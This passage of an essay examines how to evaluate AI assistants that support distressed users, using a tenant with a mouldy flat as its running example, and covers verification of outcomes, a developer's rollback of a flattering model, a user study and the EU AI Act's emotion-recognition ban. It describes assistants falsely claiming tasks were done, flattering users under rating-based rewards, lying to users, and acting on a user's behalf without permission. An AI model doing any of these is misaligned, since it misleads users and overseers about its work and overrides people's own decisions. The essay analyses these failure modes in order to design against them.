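However, someone has to check whether the problem was fixed. An assistant that reports its own successes has a reason to count an email to the landlord as a repair, and a landlord who reports them may just paint over the mould. American nursing homes improved their published figures by changing diagnoses, and landlords and software companies would face similar temptations. The best evidence comes from someone who gains nothing from the result, such as an inspector, or from a record the assistant can't edit, such as the airline's list of bookings.

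Checks can be rare if the penalty for a false report is large enough. Suppose an assistant that couldn't book a ticket scores 0 for admitting it, 1 for an unchecked false claim that it did, and −*P* for a checked one. If the company checks one conversation in twenty, a false claim scores 0.95 − 0.05*P* on average, so honesty scores higher only if *P* is above 19. The penalty for admitting failure must also be small, unlike in the booking experiment, where users marked it down.

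Where no record exists, the company could message the tenant two months after the conversation to ask whether the wall is dry and whether the child still coughs. These questions are better than asking how she feels, though people who have moved out or given up may not answer. Walls also dry by themselves in summer. To account for this, the company could randomly assign tenants to one of two versions of the assistant and compare how many flats get repaired. If 30% of landlords fix the damp with the old version and 40% with the new one, about 350 tenants in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company could then choose the better version without having to reward the assistant for each conversation separately.

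Follow-up reduces privacy, since the company must remember the problem and contact the tenant about it. Someone must also decide what the problem was, which is much harder with a marriage than with mould. An assistant rewarded for "resolved" marriages might push couples towards whichever ending it could record soonest. For many troubles, the only sensible measure is whether the person later thinks the conversation helped her do what she had decided to do, and this has the same difficulties as judging by her final preferences.

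### What developers promise and what young adults ask for

The largest developers already say that they don't want their chatbots to put a pleasant conversation ahead of a person's long-term interests. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came to do than about how long they stay. It also wrote that ChatGPT should help people think through a decision such as whether to leave a partner, instead of making it for them. A few months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the chatbot flatter its users. It traced the fault partly to an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

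The constitution Anthropic published for its chatbot Claude in January 2026 warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. It accepts a user's reliance on Claude only if she would endorse it on reflection. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while also helping her find other support in her life.

These are sensible aims, and neither company tells its chatbot to minimise distress. But a document describes what a developer wants, and users can't tell from it how the training rewards work or whether anybody's problem got solved. "What people came to do" is also ambiguous, because the conversation succeeds by that standard if the tenant came to feel better and leaves feeling better.

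*I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (Liu and Ishfaq, 2026) reports a study of what young adults would like to happen after such a conversation. The 17 participants were in the United States, aged 20 to 25, and all had mild or moderate symptoms of distress. Each chose two of four situations they might face: telling someone close about a mental health problem, handling a conflict, learning to cope with emotions, and getting professional care. They designed chatbots for these situations and divided the work between the chatbot and the people in their lives.

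Much of the help participants wanted was with the next step. One had used a chatbot to plan a difficult conversation, including how to leave it if it went badly. Another had collected facts that would help her family take her seriously. Several wanted suggestions they could put into their own words, and one wanted help finding a therapist after struggling through therapists' CVs by hand. Participants also thought a chatbot that taught coping skills should gradually withdraw as people improved. One suggested it should stop answering when someone keeps asking the same question.

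They also described failures. One man asked a chatbot about a dispute, and its agreement made him more confident when he confronted the other person. A woman researched her medication with a chatbot and later stopped taking it, and her doctor didn't know how she had reached the decision. The chatbot prompted action in both cases, which shows that getting people to act isn't enough if the chatbot has heard only one side or if someone who could correct a mistake is left out.

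The study can't show how many people prefer practical help to comfort, because its scenarios told participants that they were turning to the chatbot for something other than comfort, such as working out what to tell a friend. The researchers also excluded people with severe symptoms, who may want something different. The study does provide a list of practical tasks that a supportive chatbot could do.

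Connecting people to others who can help is one of those jobs, and the helpers needn't be therapists. In Britain, doctors can refer patients to link workers, who put them in touch with local groups and with advice on debt or housing. In American medical-legal partnerships, clinics work with lawyers who can press a landlord to remove mould that is making a patient's asthma worse. An assistant could refer the tenant to services like these, or to a tenants' association. But it could also give her a phone number just to end the conversation. If the advice centre has a three-month waiting list, the referral hasn't helped her yet, so a company should count the people who got help instead of the people it referred.

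### What EU law bans

Laws are harder to change than developers' own policies. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a school in the EU can't use AI to judge from camera footage whether pupils are bored, and an employer can't use it to monitor anger in workers' voices.

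The European Commission's guidelines on the ban interpret the exception narrowly. An employer can't rely on it to monitor stress in general or to detect burnout. But the guidelines also interpret the ban narrowly, as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or pulse, so it doesn't apply to software that estimates someone's mood from the words she types. The guidelines aren't binding, and the wording of the ban doesn't mention biometric data, so a court could interpret it more broadly.

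Under the Commission's interpretation, a call-centre program that detected strain in agents' voices would be illegal, but one that estimated their stress from queue times and customer surveys probably wouldn't be. The ban protects workers but not customers, so a company may still analyse how angry its callers sound. Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition from biometric data but treats such systems as high-risk and requires that people be told about them.

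The tenant types to her assistant at home, so the ban doesn't affect her. It restricts *detecting* emotions but not how a system responds to them. A company could train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings until it soothed everybody, without ever analysing a face. Another part of the Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. This might cover an assistant whose lies about the mould led a mother to drop her complaint, if her child became seriously ill as a result. It would be much harder to apply to an assistant that comforted her truthfully every night and never mentioned the inspector.

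The ban removes one easy way for employers to manage their workers' feelings, and it protects people from software that misreads them, but it can't make an employer hire more staff. It might even hide a problem if a rising stress score would have persuaded a manager to shorten shifts. Employers can still ask workers how they are, though, and workers can decide what to reveal.

### When someone only wants comfort

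An assistant that always tries to fix the cause of distress could be exhausting. The tenant may write at midnight because she has had a horrible day and wants sympathy, and a draft complaint to the landlord would feel like a rebuff. When Tencent's researchers trained a chatbot on the moods of simulated users, its early attempts at advice lowered those moods. Liu and Ishfaq's participants had similar complaints about real chatbots. One man didn't want a chatbot to call a relationship problem a "deal-breaker", because he wanted to decide that himself. A woman had to warn her chatbot in advance that she found it hard to get space from people, and that suggesting it would upset her more.

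Fixing the cause without permission can also do harm. If the assistant reported the landlord without asking her, he might refuse to renew her lease. She may already know about the inspector and be waiting until she has found somewhere else to live. An assistant that treats every expression of distress as a problem to fix makes decisions that are hers, as Williamson's humanoids do when they protect people from every risk.

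The objection is a good reason to let people choose the kind of help they get, but not to count a problem as solved because the user has been comforted. The assistant can ask the user whether she would like to talk or to work on the damp, and just listen if she wants to talk. A score could count that conversation as neither a success nor a failure at fixing the wall. The next day the assistant could offer once to help with the complaint, and drop the subject if she refused.

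Her wishes count for less when somebody else is suffering. She can choose to put up with the damp, but her child is breathing the same air and hasn't made that choice. A friend who had promised not to nag would probably still mention the inspector again if the cough got worse, and an assistant could reasonably do the same.
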